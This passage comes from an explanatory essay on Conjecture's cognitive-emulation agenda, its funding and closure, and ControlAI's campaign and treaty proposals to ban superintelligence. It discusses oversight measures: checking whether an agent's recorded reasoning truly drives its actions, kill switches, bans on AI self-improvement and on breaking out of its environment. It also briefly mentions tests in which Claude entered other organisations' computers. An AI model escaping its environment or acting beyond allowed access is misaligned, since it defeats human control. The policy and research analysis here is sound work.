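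The result also does not cover misuse, uncoordinated mistakes, or agents that someone builds with the Predictor. It measures safety against what a perfect reasoner would expect from the data, so it can miss dangers that the data do not reveal. Bengio and colleagues state what the program that separates claims from facts must do, but they do not give a finished algorithm for it. Conjecture's readers made the same complaint about *Cognitive Emulation*. Unlike Conjecture, LawZero published its assumptions in enough detail for other researchers to challenge them one by one.

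Scientist AI gives up less ability than a CoEm would, because its core can be a large, opaque network and its knowledge is not limited to the human range. LawZero can therefore keep using deep learning at scale, which Conjecture wanted to avoid. People can also add Scientist AI as a guardrail to an agent they already use. This largely avoids a complaint from one of Conjecture's early critics, who said that a small organisation contributes most through parts that others can attach to their own systems, and that a CoEm would matter only if Conjecture succeeded extraordinarily well. However, a good guardrail could also encourage companies to release stronger agents.

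LawZero also has far more money than Conjecture's readers thought Conjecture had. It started with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). The chip company Nvidia had donated computing power in July to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI.

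What LawZero does not yet have is a demonstration. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions behind the proof. The organisation's research list includes an experiment on whether existing language models can detect interference with their internal activity, but no results from a complete Scientist AI. It plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

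### The public record, and a test that would settle the question

No public test of a CoEm is known. Conjecture invited readers of its 2023 introduction to request a demonstration, but gave no scores or comparisons. In the 2024 roadmap, Leahy and Alfour reported "significant progress" on teaching models deliberately, but again gave no results. The public examples for their platform, Tactics, were small games. These show that the software ran, but not whether Conjecture could predict or limit the abilities of the language models Tactics called.

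Conjecture's secrecy makes the gap hard to interpret. The company may have had good results and kept them private because it thought they would speed up dangerous AI, or it may never have had any. Either way, it left outsiders no evidence that a CoEm could do valuable work within limits its builders had set in advance.

A convincing test would use a weeks-long job that general agents already do well, such as maintaining a medium-sized piece of software. Before running their system, the builders would publish what it could and could not do. Outside experts with full access would then try to make it exceed those limits. Others would compare its results and total cost with those of a general agent. The cost would have to include the hours people spent building the workflow and reading its traces, because this labor is likely to make a CoEm expensive.

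The experts would also need to check that the traces were accurate. They could alter one recorded step, such as the stated cause of a bug, and see whether the later steps changed as the trace implied. If the system made the same repair anyway, the recorded reasoning had not produced it.

Finally, the builders would replace the system's language model with a stronger one, repeat the whole test, and then run many copies at high speed. If the published limits held and the cost stayed close to the general agent's, Leahy and Alfour would have been right that people can build useful AI within bounds. If the limits failed as soon as the stronger model went in, they had held only because the old model was weak. If the builders could match the general agent only by handing more and more of the work to steps marked as Magic, the readers who expected hand-built reasoning to lose again would have been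 right.

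## Whether a company could pay for the research

Comparing cognitive emulation with general agents would have taken years of paid work, and Conjecture planned to fund its research through investors and, later, customers. Leahy, Black and Alfour founded a company because they thought it would let them raise large sums quickly while staying free to expand their alignment research. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, Leahy had also come to think that EleutherAI's volunteer structure limited sustained safety work.

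A charity in this field depends on a few large funders. A company can raise money from any investor who expects a profit, and can pay for research out of sales if its products succeed. But Conjecture could not sell the polytope work or an essay about simulators. To give its shareholders a return, it had to find something else to sell, preferably something that would not speed up the race to AGI.

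### Money and staff

Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from venture capitalists, who buy shares in many young companies and expect a few big successes to pay for the failures. Conjecture said its backers included Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe; the investor Daniel Gross; and Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI. Arthur Breitman, a founder of Tezos, the cryptocurrency Alfour had worked on, also invested. So did Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

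Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — Total Funding Raised* gives a much higher figure, $25 million by December 2022. The wiki's check in March 2026 marked it "unverifiable" because the cited source was a product page on Conjecture's website with no financial information. Earlier fundraising is unlikely to explain the difference, since Conjecture had only about four people in late 2021. The $10 million figure has somewhat better support. It comes from a critique that Conjecture's leaders read in draft. They did not dispute the figure in their published reply, though they declined to go through the draft line by line. The figure covers only 2022, and Conjecture may have raised more later.

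The company also tried to raise a Series B, a later and usually larger sale of shares, from investors aligned with effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding for AI safety. It wanted the money so it could be primarily an alignment research organisation. Some funders from the movement contributed, but far less than Conjecture had asked for, and the round largely failed.

In August 2022, Conjecture discussed its plans with the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making organisation, and with about 15 people who could recommend grants from it. Conjecture's leaders later called this a deeper audit than almost any other AI safety organisation had undergone. The fund ended when FTX collapsed three months later. Conjecture lost a possible source of money, but the timing alone does not show that the collapse caused its Series B to fail.

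In its November 2022 retrospective, Conjecture listed raising investment among the main tasks of its first eight months, and its leaders said they should have turned to products and venture capital sooner. Its critics attributed that turn to the failed funding round. Both accounts can be true, but a research group that sells a product because it has run out of other funders has less freedom than one that does so by choice, since it has to keep selling even if the product starts to distort its research.

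By mid-2023 Conjecture had grown from its first team of four to at least 22 people, most of whom had joined in 2022. It was also the legal and financial host in London for MATS and ARENA, two programmes that train alignment researchers. Growth slowed in 2023, which critics attributed mainly to the company's failure to raise enough money to expand. In February 2024, Conjecture said it had 20 staff.

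If each of Conjecture's 22 employees cost $200,000 a year, including pay, office space and computing, the company would have spent $4.4 million a year, and $10 million would have lasted about 27 months. Unless its real costs were much lower, it needed substantial sales or new investors well before 2026.

### Three products for three kinds of customer

Conjecture's first product, Verbalize, turned recorded speech into text. The company released it in early 2023 as an online service for individual customers. About a third of its staff worked on products at the time. Critics found Verbalize easy to use but thought it no more powerful than existing models that anyone could download, such as OpenAI's Whisper. They knew of no detailed comparison, and it was too early to judge sales. But Otter, Fireflies and Gong already sold competing services, so Conjecture would have had to win customers on convenience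 or price.

Verbalize also had little connection to cognitive emulation. It could have paid for the research, but even a great success would not have tested whether people can build AI within known limits. Leahy planned to keep building and testing more product ideas on top of the company's own language models.

A year later, the company tried to sell the research itself. In a post for its second anniversary, Leahy wrote that Conjecture was "all in on CoEm" and already working with its first enterprise customers. He did not name them or give sales figures. Conjecture had its first ideas for cognitive emulation in late summer 2022 but was not sure the approach was right until early 2024, about a year after announcing it as its single unifying agenda.

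The anniversary post described a more specific method than the 2023 proposal. Conjecture would divide a task into basic building blocks and make each one work perfectly before combining them. To do this it used fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow set of examples), synthetic data (examples generated by software) and scaffolding (ordinary code that controls what a model receives and what happens to its output).

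Leahy wrote that businesses needed a system that carried out instructions reliably and that they had no use for "a quirky brain in a jar with a personality disorder". He thought a CoEm might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but would complete ten simple tasks in the order given, every time. If it could do a task once, it could repeat it any number of times without error.

That promise is extremely hard to keep. A customer who runs a ten-step task 1,000 times needs 10,000 correct steps. To have a 90% chance of getting them all right, the system can average no more than about one error per 95,000 steps. Ordinary code can be that reliable when programmers can specify the task exactly. A language model that reads varied documents is far less likely to be, and Leahy offered no measurements to support the claim. Ten months later, the company's roadmap placed cognitive emulation in the last of five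 phases, with only some of the work done.

Conjecture also used the roadmap to present Tactics and CTAC, its tools for programmers who build software around language models. In less than two years, the company had offered products to three kinds of customer.

| Period | Offer | Intended customer | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Verbalize, a transcription service | Individuals | No commercial success by June 2023 |
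| Early 2024 | Reliable AI systems based on CoEm | Companies | First customers, unnamed |
| December 2024 | Tactics and CTAC | Programmers | Tactics open for early testing |

These customers differ in how they find products and what they will pay, so Conjecture could use little of what it learned from selling to one when selling to the next. Its staff of about twenty had to sell to all of them while also doing research that the company called difficult and unfinished.

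### The anonymous critique

In June 2023 an anonymous group published a long critique of Conjecture. They presented themselves as experienced members of the AI safety community, and the company believed there were two of them. They had already criticised Redwood Research, another alignment organisation, and were preparing a similar piece on Anthropic. They attacked Conjecture's business as well as the quality of its research, its outreach to governments, and Leahy's changing positions on releasing language models.

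Some of their evidence came from confidential sources that readers could not check, but their commercial argument relied much less on such sources. As far as they knew, many of Conjecture's investors had little interest in alignment. They argued that to raise more money, Conjecture would have to show these investors a way to make a profit, and many ways to profit from AI also speed up its development. Even a harmless product might do so if its success persuaded other investors to put more money into language models.

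The critics then asked what would happen if Conjecture found a product that sold well. A competitor could probably copy it, and might make a better version by using a stronger model, such as one that OpenAI sold access to. To keep up, Conjecture would have to join the race by training leading models itself, or pay a competitor to use one. The critics allowed for exceptions, such as a product that was technically hard to build or whose market was hard for rivals to enter, but they did not think Verbalize was one.

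The critics saw a precedent in EleutherAI. CoreWeave had given the group computing power and then used its models for GooseAI, a paid service that ran language models for customers. They suspected that wanting to please such sponsors had helped push EleutherAI towards larger models and away from safety research. If the critics were right, the case shows how a funder can influence a group's work without giving orders.

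The argument about copying proved partly right. Tactics relied on large models from other companies, which was the second of the two courses the critics had described. Conjecture therefore did not have to train a leading model for the product, but the product depended on companies that could offer similar tools themselves. Relying on their models also weakened the link between sales and safety, because the more programmers used Tactics, the more they used models that Conjecture could neither explain nor limit.

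The critics thought Conjecture might eventually get stuck on its products and turn to scaling up language models for better results. They considered this danger much smaller than the one from Anthropic, which had more money and was growing faster. Conjecture's anniversary post listed building "state of the art language models" among its achievements, but gave no sizes or test results. With about $10 million, Conjecture could not have trained models on the scale of the largest laboratories, even if its investors had wanted it to.

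### Who would control a successful Conjecture

The critics understood that the founders held most of the voting shares and that venture capitalists owned about a third of the company. They pointed out that Leahy, or a majority of the owners, could overturn the infohazard policy. Employees and outsiders therefore had no guarantee that the company would keep dangerous research secret if publishing or selling it became profitable.

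They proposed "springing governance" as one remedy. The founders and investors would keep their financial stakes, but a board of outside advisers would take over their votes after an event fixed in advance, such as a sign that AGI was close or total investment passing a certain amount. The people controlling the company at its most dangerous moment would then have no financial reason to continue.

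An investment threshold is easy to apply because a company knows how much it has raised. A trigger based on AGI is much harder to apply because experts disagree about what would show that AGI is near, and the founders could dispute any proposed sign. The board would also need the power to act on its votes. The critics cited OpenAI, which was then solely controlled by a nonprofit, as a better model than Conjecture. Five months later, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after staff and investors objected.

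Conjecture never grew large enough for such a board to matter. The board would have guarded against the dangers of the company succeeding, but Conjecture struggled to pay for its research. An independent board might have made some cautious funders more willing to give, since the critics wanted any future effective altruist money to depend on better governance. The critics also wanted to see good research first, so a new board alone would not have satisfied them.

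### Conjecture's reply

Conjecture's leaders said the critique was "a hit piece", whether or not it was meant as one. They complained that it contained errors, criticised plans they had already abandoned, and relied on private conversations whose details they could not respond to. They also said that most of it came from their confidential talks with the Future Fund in 2022. The critics denied this and said that over 90% of it was based on public information and their own impressions. They softened their tone, however, and removed some figures about the company's growth plans and a reference to one private conversation.

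The leaders replied that the critics were blaming the wrong companies for the race to AGI. They argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they had always wanted to, not because investors or the market demanded it, so anyone who wanted to slow the race should push for a ban. They found it odd that the critics recommended jobs at those laboratories over jobs at Conjecture.

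This answers the accusation that Conjecture was an important cause of the race, but it does not explain how Conjecture would stay safe while seeking profit. The leaders named no product that rivals would find hard to copy, and did not respond to the proposal for an outside board. They also quoted a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for others to catch up. Anthropic may have wanted to build those models anyway, but the pitch supports the critics because it shows that promising to win the race can help a company raise money.

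Conjecture's leaders offered to publish the Future Fund discussions if the other participants agreed. They also offered to debate anyone in public, but the critics declined because they did not have the time. The leaders suggested that every AI organisation answer a standard questionnaire about its plans and beliefs. This would have made it easier to compare Conjecture with its rivals, but only Conjecture needed to answer the immediate question about its finances.

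### Speculative research and patient investors

The fullest defence of Conjecture came from a commenter who had doubts about its leadership and about cognitive emulation. The commenter thought the critics had judged Conjecture too early because it was a "hits-based" organisation, one that tries many unlikely ideas in the hope that one success will make up for the failures. After the polytope project, the commenter said, Conjecture had started a new research sprint about every two weeks, written up the preliminary results, and moved on if they looked unpromising.

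A second commenter asked how funders could choose between such organisations without looking at results, since anyone can call their work hits-based. The first commenter answered that funders should look at how a team chooses and tests its ideas. The critics agreed in principle, but pointed to the leaders' limited research record and thought $10 million and twenty people were a lot to commit to speculation. They compared Conjecture with Christiano's theory group, which had three people and a leader with well-known earlier results.

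An early lack of results is useful but limited evidence that a research team is poor. Suppose a good team has a 5% chance of an important result in each two-week sprint, and a poor team has a 1% chance. After 25 sprints, about a year's work, the good team still has a 28% chance of having found nothing (0.95<sup>25</sup>), and the poor team a 78% chance (0.99<sup>25</sup>). A year without an important result should therefore roughly triple the odds a funder gives to the team being poor. A funder with good independent reasons to trust the team could still reasonably wait another year.

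Conjecture also produced at least one important result, its work on sparse autoencoders. In 2023 its defender reported that about three people had done the work in two weeks, and that it had led several independent researchers to change direction. The critics replied that the effort behind a success has to include all the failed projects. That is fair, but the method later spread, which makes the defence stronger than it looked at the time.

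Even this success, though, gave Conjecture's shareholders nothing they could sell. The company published the method for anyone to use, and much larger laboratories soon did, which greatly benefited the field. Secrecy would not have solved the problem, because funders cannot easily judge results that a company keeps to itself. Safety research is a poor way to repay investors because it is most valuable when everyone adopts it.

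The commenters and critics also disagreed about what Leahy had told investors. The defender had heard from current or former staff that Leahy spoke openly with investors about reducing the risk of extinction, and that everyone who invested knew what they were investing in. The critics had heard from several people close to the negotiations that he offered investors a much more product-centred plan than he offered effective altruists. They also noted that Friedman had expressed scepticism about AI safety and strongly supported open-source AI, which seemed to conflict with Conjecture's secrecy.

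Both accounts may be partly true, since Leahy could have explained the danger of extinction to investors and still emphasised products. Nobody in the exchange produced a document that settled the matter. The investors' sympathies probably mattered less than either side assumed. Sympathetic investors may wait longer for a profit, but a company that keeps spending more than it earns eventually has to persuade new investors, who will look at its sales.

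### The end of Conjecture

Leahy gave his account of the closure in a retrospective on his own website in March 2026. According to Buteau, he wrote that Conjecture ended after changing its product in 2025. Buteau links that change to limited funding and commercial competition, and concludes that such pressures can redirect a safety company's research. This second-hand account explains the change of product better than it explains why the new product failed to keep the company going.

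The explanation fits Conjecture's history. The company had already failed to raise enough from the funders most sympathetic to its aims, and had moved from one kind of customer to another. Competition was also getting harder. In early 2024 a business might have paid a small company to build a reliable workflow around a weak model. By 2025, general agents could do long programming tasks with much less preparation, and the companies that sold them had far larger budgets.

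The critics had been right that commercial pressure might pull Conjecture away from its research. The company did not respond by joining the race to train ever larger models, which was their worst fear. But its leaders opposed that race and lacked the money to enter it, so the outcome is weak evidence of what they would have done with a profitable product and investors eager to expand.

Buteau also reports that Leahy was glad to have worked in London, away from San Francisco's enthusiasm for faster AI. Leahy still wanted technology to serve people, but he had concluded that societies had not built institutions able to govern it, and that better technology would not make up for this. He chose to work on policy next.

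### A failed business and an untested idea

A business can fail even if its technology works, and Conjecture may have charged too little, chosen the wrong customers, or spent too much before it had a product. Of its three known offerings, only the systems for companies came close to testing cognitive emulation, and Conjecture did not publish how well they worked. Verbalize did not use the idea in any important way, and Tactics tested only whether programmers wanted better tools for working with existing models.

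Still, the closure is some evidence against the strongest claims of 2024. If Conjecture had built AI that could repeat, without ever making a mistake, any task it could do once, banks, insurers and many other businesses would have had good reason to pay for it. The company instead ran short of money two years later, which suggests that the systems were less reliable than Leahy had promised, too expensive, or useful for too few tasks. The closure doesn't show which of these was the problem. An unreliable system would need better research, whereas a reliable but expensive one might only need more time and cheaper models.

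The closure is much weaker evidence against the long-term proposal. Leahy and Alfour had always expected their method to be slower than the mainstream one. Conjecture also never had the money for the most ambitious part of its roadmap, building a language model whose knowledge developers could add piece by piece, so it abandoned that work without learning whether it would succeed.

Governments may be able to support a related idea for longer, judging by LawZero, the nonprofit building Scientist AI. Canada and Germany have committed up to thirty times what Conjecture is known to have raised in 2022, counted in Canadian dollars, and neither government needs LawZero to sell a product first. But Bengio, LawZero's founder, was already one of the most famous researchers in AI, and by 2026 governments were much more worried about its risks. If Conjecture had been a nonprofit in 2022, it would have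 had to ask largely the same funders who had given it less money than it wanted.

Customers will pay for limits on AI when those limits make it more reliable or easier to audit. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would affect everyone, because each buyer gets a weaker system while its competitors share the protection. A government can change this by requiring every company to accept the same limits, which a small software company has no power to do.

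## Why Conjecture's leaders turned to campaigning

Conjecture's leaders were already asking governments for such limits in 2023, when the company was still selling Verbalize and looking for investors, so a failed business was not their reason for starting the campaign. The campaign came from the same pessimism as cognitive emulation. If nobody can align superintelligence before somebody builds it, a safer design that needs many more years is of little use unless something stops the builders in the meantime.

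### From pessimism to prohibition

An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone, whoever built it, so one careful company cannot protect even its own customers. Miotti made this point in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Even if one company learned to control its systems, competitors at home or abroad could still release dangerous ones. Only governments can order every company to stop, and punish those that carry on.

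The leading companies preferred to set their own limits. Under a responsible scaling policy, a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to respond if it finds any. Miotti (2023) objected in *Taking control* that this reverses the usual burden of proof. The builder of a nuclear plant has to show beforehand that the plant will be safe, whereas an AI company could continue until a test revealed danger. The policies also let a company abandon its promises if it thought a competitor was being reckless. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally, which supports Miotti's doubts about promises that no one can enforce.

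A ban would also remove competition for Conjecture's own approach, cognitive emulation. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) name it as a possible safer design in a footnote to *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, but concede there that such designs cannot compete with black boxes that get more computing power. They compare a ban to the restrictions on leaded petrol, which gave unleaded petrol time to improve and eventually overtake it. But working unleaded petrol was already on sale, whereas nobody had publicly shown a working cognitive emulation system.

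The case for campaigning also depends on campaigners being able to persuade enough governments, and on those governments being able to verify that others are complying. Neither follows from pessimism about alignment, so someone could agree with everything in *The Compendium* about the danger and still think a ban hopeless.

Delay can also appeal to people who are less pessimistic than Leahy, provided that somebody uses the extra time well. In July 2026, six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for a slower approach to superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they wanted its development to take perhaps a decade instead of one year, so that society could prepare and solve more of the problems.

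### How ControlAI grew out of Conjecture

Miotti was doing policy work at Conjecture before ControlAI had a public record. In July 2023 he published priorities for the British government's new AI taskforce on Conjecture's website. The MAGIC paper, from October, lists Conjecture as his employer. *Taking control*, from later that month, lists "Control AI & Conjecture", with a ControlAI email address. Miotti, at least, was therefore working for both organisations as the campaign began.

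Accounts differ on whether Leahy co-founded ControlAI or advised it. ControlAI calls Miotti "the founder" and names no co-founder, which is good reason not to call Leahy one but does not show that he was formally an adviser. Leahy campaigned with ControlAI in October 2023, later wrote *The Compendium* with Miotti, and took a post at ControlAI in March 2026.

The 2023 campaign targeted the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held that November. ControlAI commissioned a YouGov poll in which 74% of British respondents said the government should prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities". Miotti cited it as evidence that the public was ready for strong measures. It is weak evidence that governments were ready, because respondents had nothing to lose by agreeing with a pollster, while a ban would cost some companies a lot of money.

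### What the proposals would ban

The campaigners changed their proposals several times over the next two years. In 2024, Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least twenty years. In 2025, ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* set out a method for getting such policies into law. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes the agency each country would set up.

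Most of the limits are on the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication.

| Proposal | What it would ban | Computing limits | Who would enforce it | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC and *Taking control*, 2023 | Advanced AI outside one international laboratory | Ban above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, regulation above a lower limit | Member states and the laboratory itself | Narrow AI anywhere, advanced AI inside the laboratory |
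| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Superintelligence for at least 20 years, and abilities that could lead to it | Licences above set amounts | National regulators, then an international agency | Narrow AI and research towards controllable AI |
| Direct Institutional Plan, 2025 | Superintelligence and three kinds of dangerous system, at any size | Licences for training above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and for data centres above 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second | National regulators, with a treaty later | Specialised AI, and larger models with a licence |

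### One permitted laboratory

MAGIC would have been the only place allowed to train the most advanced models. Hausenloy and colleagues expected enforcement to start with cloud companies, which rent out most of the computing power that AI developers use and already track the size of training runs. Each member state would order cloud companies in its territory to block runs above the limit. Members would then keep a directory of advanced AI chips and refuse to export chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

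The laboratory's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and redesign them until they were understandable and provably safe. They would then increase the models' abilities slowly, and stop whenever they could not prove the next model safe. The first products would be narrow scientific systems, for instance in medicine, and members would share the results. Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that the aim was "not absolute prohibition", and if everything went well, the laboratory would go on to build powerful general AI.

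They acknowledged that one laboratory would probably progress more slowly than many competing groups, and suggested that a network of fewer than ten might be better. They also worried, as Leahy had about infohazards, that the treaty laboratory's research could itself be dangerous. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a smaller black box, anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest models and make them much stronger. The laboratory would therefore have to check its findings before sharing them, even with member states.

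*Taking control* also proposed an emergency "kill switch". Government staff would watch for signs of danger and raise an alarm. Regulators would then tell the developer or its cloud provider to halt a training run or withdraw a model. They would hold regular drills, which might involve taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

The limits were strict. Miotti described 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT, but outside estimates put GPT-4, which was already on sale, at about twenty times that. Miotti and Akash Wasil also drafted a treaty, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, which sets the lower "danger threshold" at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Training GPT-3 took roughly 300 times as much. Above the lower limit, a developer would have to prove to a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low, which Miotti admitted experts did not know how to do.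 Applied literally, the rule would also have banned models of GPT-3's size until someone worked out what would count as evidence.

### Twenty years and four prohibitions

*A Narrow Path* shifted the emphasis from a single laboratory to particular AI abilities. Its first phase would prevent superintelligence for twenty years. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the twenty-year target was partly a way to make the authors check, for every measure, whether the whole set would last that long. He also thought building new institutions and a new science would take most of that time.

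In the second phase, governments would create an international system that could survive rivalry between them. In the third, researchers would build what the plan calls transformative AI, powerful enough to change the economy but still under human control. They would first need a way to measure intelligence. Miotti compared the present to the time before thermometers, when people could tell hot from cold but could not make precise predictions about heat.

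The plan would forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems or breaking out of the environment their developers run them in. It would also forbid unbounded systems, whose abilities developers cannot predict. These three prohibitions, and one on superintelligence itself, became the four in ControlAI's later model for a regulator.

The ban on unbounded systems turned Conjecture's design goal into a legal requirement. AlphaFold and a program that looks for cancer in scans would both pass easily. Miotti thought a general model could pass too, if its developer could show, for example, that it had never learned any chemistry. The "Empty Language Model" in Conjecture's roadmap, which would gain its knowledge one fact at a time, was an attempt to make such a guarantee possible.

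### From citizens to lawmakers

*The Compendium* explained to ordinary readers why they should want such policies and how they could help. It advised them to speak publicly about the danger, organise with others and take part in politics. The advice did not include a computing limit or new powers for any agency, which the campaigners left to *A Narrow Path*. Some readers thought that posting online and talking to friends was a feeble response to the possible end of humanity. The authors replied that they had written mainly for newcomers, and that a closing passage on how these small actions would add up was not ready, so they had cut it.

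The first step of the Direct Institutional Plan is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies leading to it. The second is to explain those policies to everyone with a part in the democratic process, including civil servants and journalists as well as lawmakers, and ask each person to take a public position. Anyone can follow the plan without joining ControlAI.

ControlAI's reasons for preferring campaigning to more research come from its meetings with British parliamentarians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes politicians who have two to five staff and no time to search for technical papers. Many were surprised to learn that nobody programs an AI system to deceive its users. She argues that research is necessary at first, but that after a point, months spent on a fine detail achieve less than a conversation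 with someone who can act. ControlAI also expected support to spread by itself once enough politicians knew about the problem, because each new supporter would make it less risky for the next to join.

The plan starts with a request that falls short of its final aim. More than a hundred British parliamentarians have backed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and does not mention a ban. ControlAI raised prohibition more directly as politicians came to know the subject. This is an ordinary way to build a coalition, but signing the statement does not show that a politician supports the four prohibitions.

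ControlAI wants a regulator that would license developers, large data centres and companies that build applications on a licensed model, though applications that added no significant abilities would get automatic approval. The regulator could revoke licences, delete AI systems and pursue criminal charges. A safety board would set the limits, with advice from scientists, and could order that a model be shut down. Britain and other countries would create this regulator by giving legal powers to their AI safety institutes, which were set up to study and test models.

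### Where to draw the line

A law against superintelligence must define it, and ControlAI's definitions differ. Its front page describes AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. The Direct Institutional Plan refers to systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The model regulator would forbid AI that surpasses "human intelligence in general tasks". A system slightly better than most professionals at most office work could break the regulator's rule without coming close to meeting the other two definitions. A legislature might act too late if it chose the highest threshold, or ban products that many people already use if it chose the lowest.

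The campaigners' own argument about risk makes this harder. If no science lets developers predict which abilities a training run will produce, they cannot know in advance whether the resulting model will break a rule about abilities. ControlAI would deal with this by forbidding the steps that lead to superintelligence and making developers show beforehand that a model will not use forbidden abilities. Nobody would then have to recognise superintelligence when it arrives, but the dispute would shift to the earlier steps.

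Miotti said that under the ban on AI improving AI, GPT-4 could not contribute considerably to the development of GPT-5, but developers could use AI to transcribe their meetings and Nvidia could use it to design chips. Most of the difficult cases lie between these examples. Researchers at AI companies, for instance, now routinely ask language models for code and use it to improve the next model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) mentions major technology companies that say AI writes a substantial fraction of their code. Miotti said that every law has borderline cases and that courts settle them. But courts take years, and a rule that allowed all routine help with coding would miss much of the self-improvement it was meant to stop.

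The breakout rule is also broad, because it would let the regulator forbid a system from accessing outside networks, even with permission, if the regulator judged the access unsafe. The rule would have covered the tests in which Claude entered other organisations' computers. It could also cover an office agent that reads its owner's email, depending on who sat on the safety board.

### Checking that others have stopped

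Campaigners focused on controlling computing power because inspectors can find it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings, use a lot of electricity and come from only a few manufacturers. Miotti compared the chips to the uranium in a nuclear programme, and proposed an international agency similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate that probably about thirty organisations could assemble enough chips for a leading model.

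ControlAI's limit for data centres, 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, leaves a wide margin. A site just below it has about a hundred Nvidia H100 chips. Running continuously at full speed, it would need more than three years to reach the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at which training requires a licence. Thirty such sites together could in theory reach it in about six weeks, so inspectors would also have to look for groups of small sites sharing one job.

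The larger problem is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and warn that better algorithms weaken it over time. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed can do that in about 29 days. If efficiency triples every year, after four years the same model needs only 1/81 as much computing, and about a dozen H100s can train it in a month.

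The campaigners expected this and proposed lowering the limits as methods improved. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that Heim and Koessler would revise limits as often as every couple of months, whereas Miotti and Wasil's treaty has governments meet at least once a year in Geneva. Lower limits also bring more people under inspection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that shows how far this might go. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty bans all training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, monitors runs above 10<sup>22</sup>, and covers any cluster with the power of 16 H100s.

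Critics object that a worldwide ban would require authoritarian control over technology. Miotti answered that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their back garden, and few people consider that tyranny. He added that early limits would protect privacy, because governments would have to watch everyone far more closely once dangerous models had spread. That is a good argument for acting early, but a twenty-year ban would also require closer surveillance over time, because the hardware needed to break it would keep shrinking.

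A limit on training also doesn't cover computing done after training. OpenAI's o1, for example, improved its answers by doing more calculation after a user asked a question. Miotti agreed that limits on training do not capture this well, and concluded that policy should not rely on computing limits alone. The regulator ControlAI proposed would also forbid dangerous abilities in models below the limits. Regulators would then have to rely on tests of finished models, but Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI safety institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.

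### If a rival goes ahead

Suppose the leaders of two powerful states both believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. If each trusts the other to stop, neither has a reason to build it. But a leader who expects the other side to continue may think that the catastrophe will come anyway, and that if the experts turn out to be wrong, it is better to have built it first. Governments therefore need evidence that their rivals have stopped as well as persuasion that the danger is real, so the campaign's two additional premises depend on each other.

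Miotti replies that nobody can win this race, because the only winner would be the superintelligence. *Taking control* proposed sanctions and chip export controls for governments that did not accept this, and technical expertise for those that joined. Miotti also pointed to the Cold War, when scientists and officials on both sides helped keep nuclear weapons under control despite deep distrust.

The nuclear precedent offers only limited reassurance about a ban on superintelligence. India, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and the world survived those failures. ControlAI warns that superintelligence built anywhere could cause human extinction, so by its own account a ban would have to work every time. The campaigners' best answer is that a determined state can mine and enrich uranium, but very few can make advanced chips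 without foreign equipment. That advantage will last only as long as the supply chain stays concentrated and a dangerous model needs too many chips to hide.

Some governance researchers doubt that governments could agree on a treaty soon enough. According to Scholefield and colleagues, these researchers cite geopolitical and economic competition, the different approaches of the United States, China and the European Union, and the time needed to negotiate and ratify any agreement. They would rather strengthen existing institutions and voluntary standards. Scholefield and colleagues themselves propose a treaty that would permit development above a computing limit under strict oversight, and let a network of national safety institutes pause it if the risk became unacceptable. This would require less of governments than a ban, but the institutes would have to recognise an unacceptable risk in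 time, which the campaigners think no one can yet do.

*Taking control* had expected most of the major AI powers to sign a treaty within twelve months of the British summit, but that deadline passed in November 2024 without one. At the summit, 28 governments had agreed to act on severe risks, but the companies' commitments remained voluntary. ControlAI now wants individual countries to pass their own laws first to build pressure for a treaty, and gives no date. ControlAI was already working in Britain, so it was a practical place to begin. But Miotti had noted in 2023 that American companies were developing the most advanced and dangerous systems, so a British law could set an example without stopping most of the work it was meant to prevent.

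## What the campaign has achieved and what critics say of its methods

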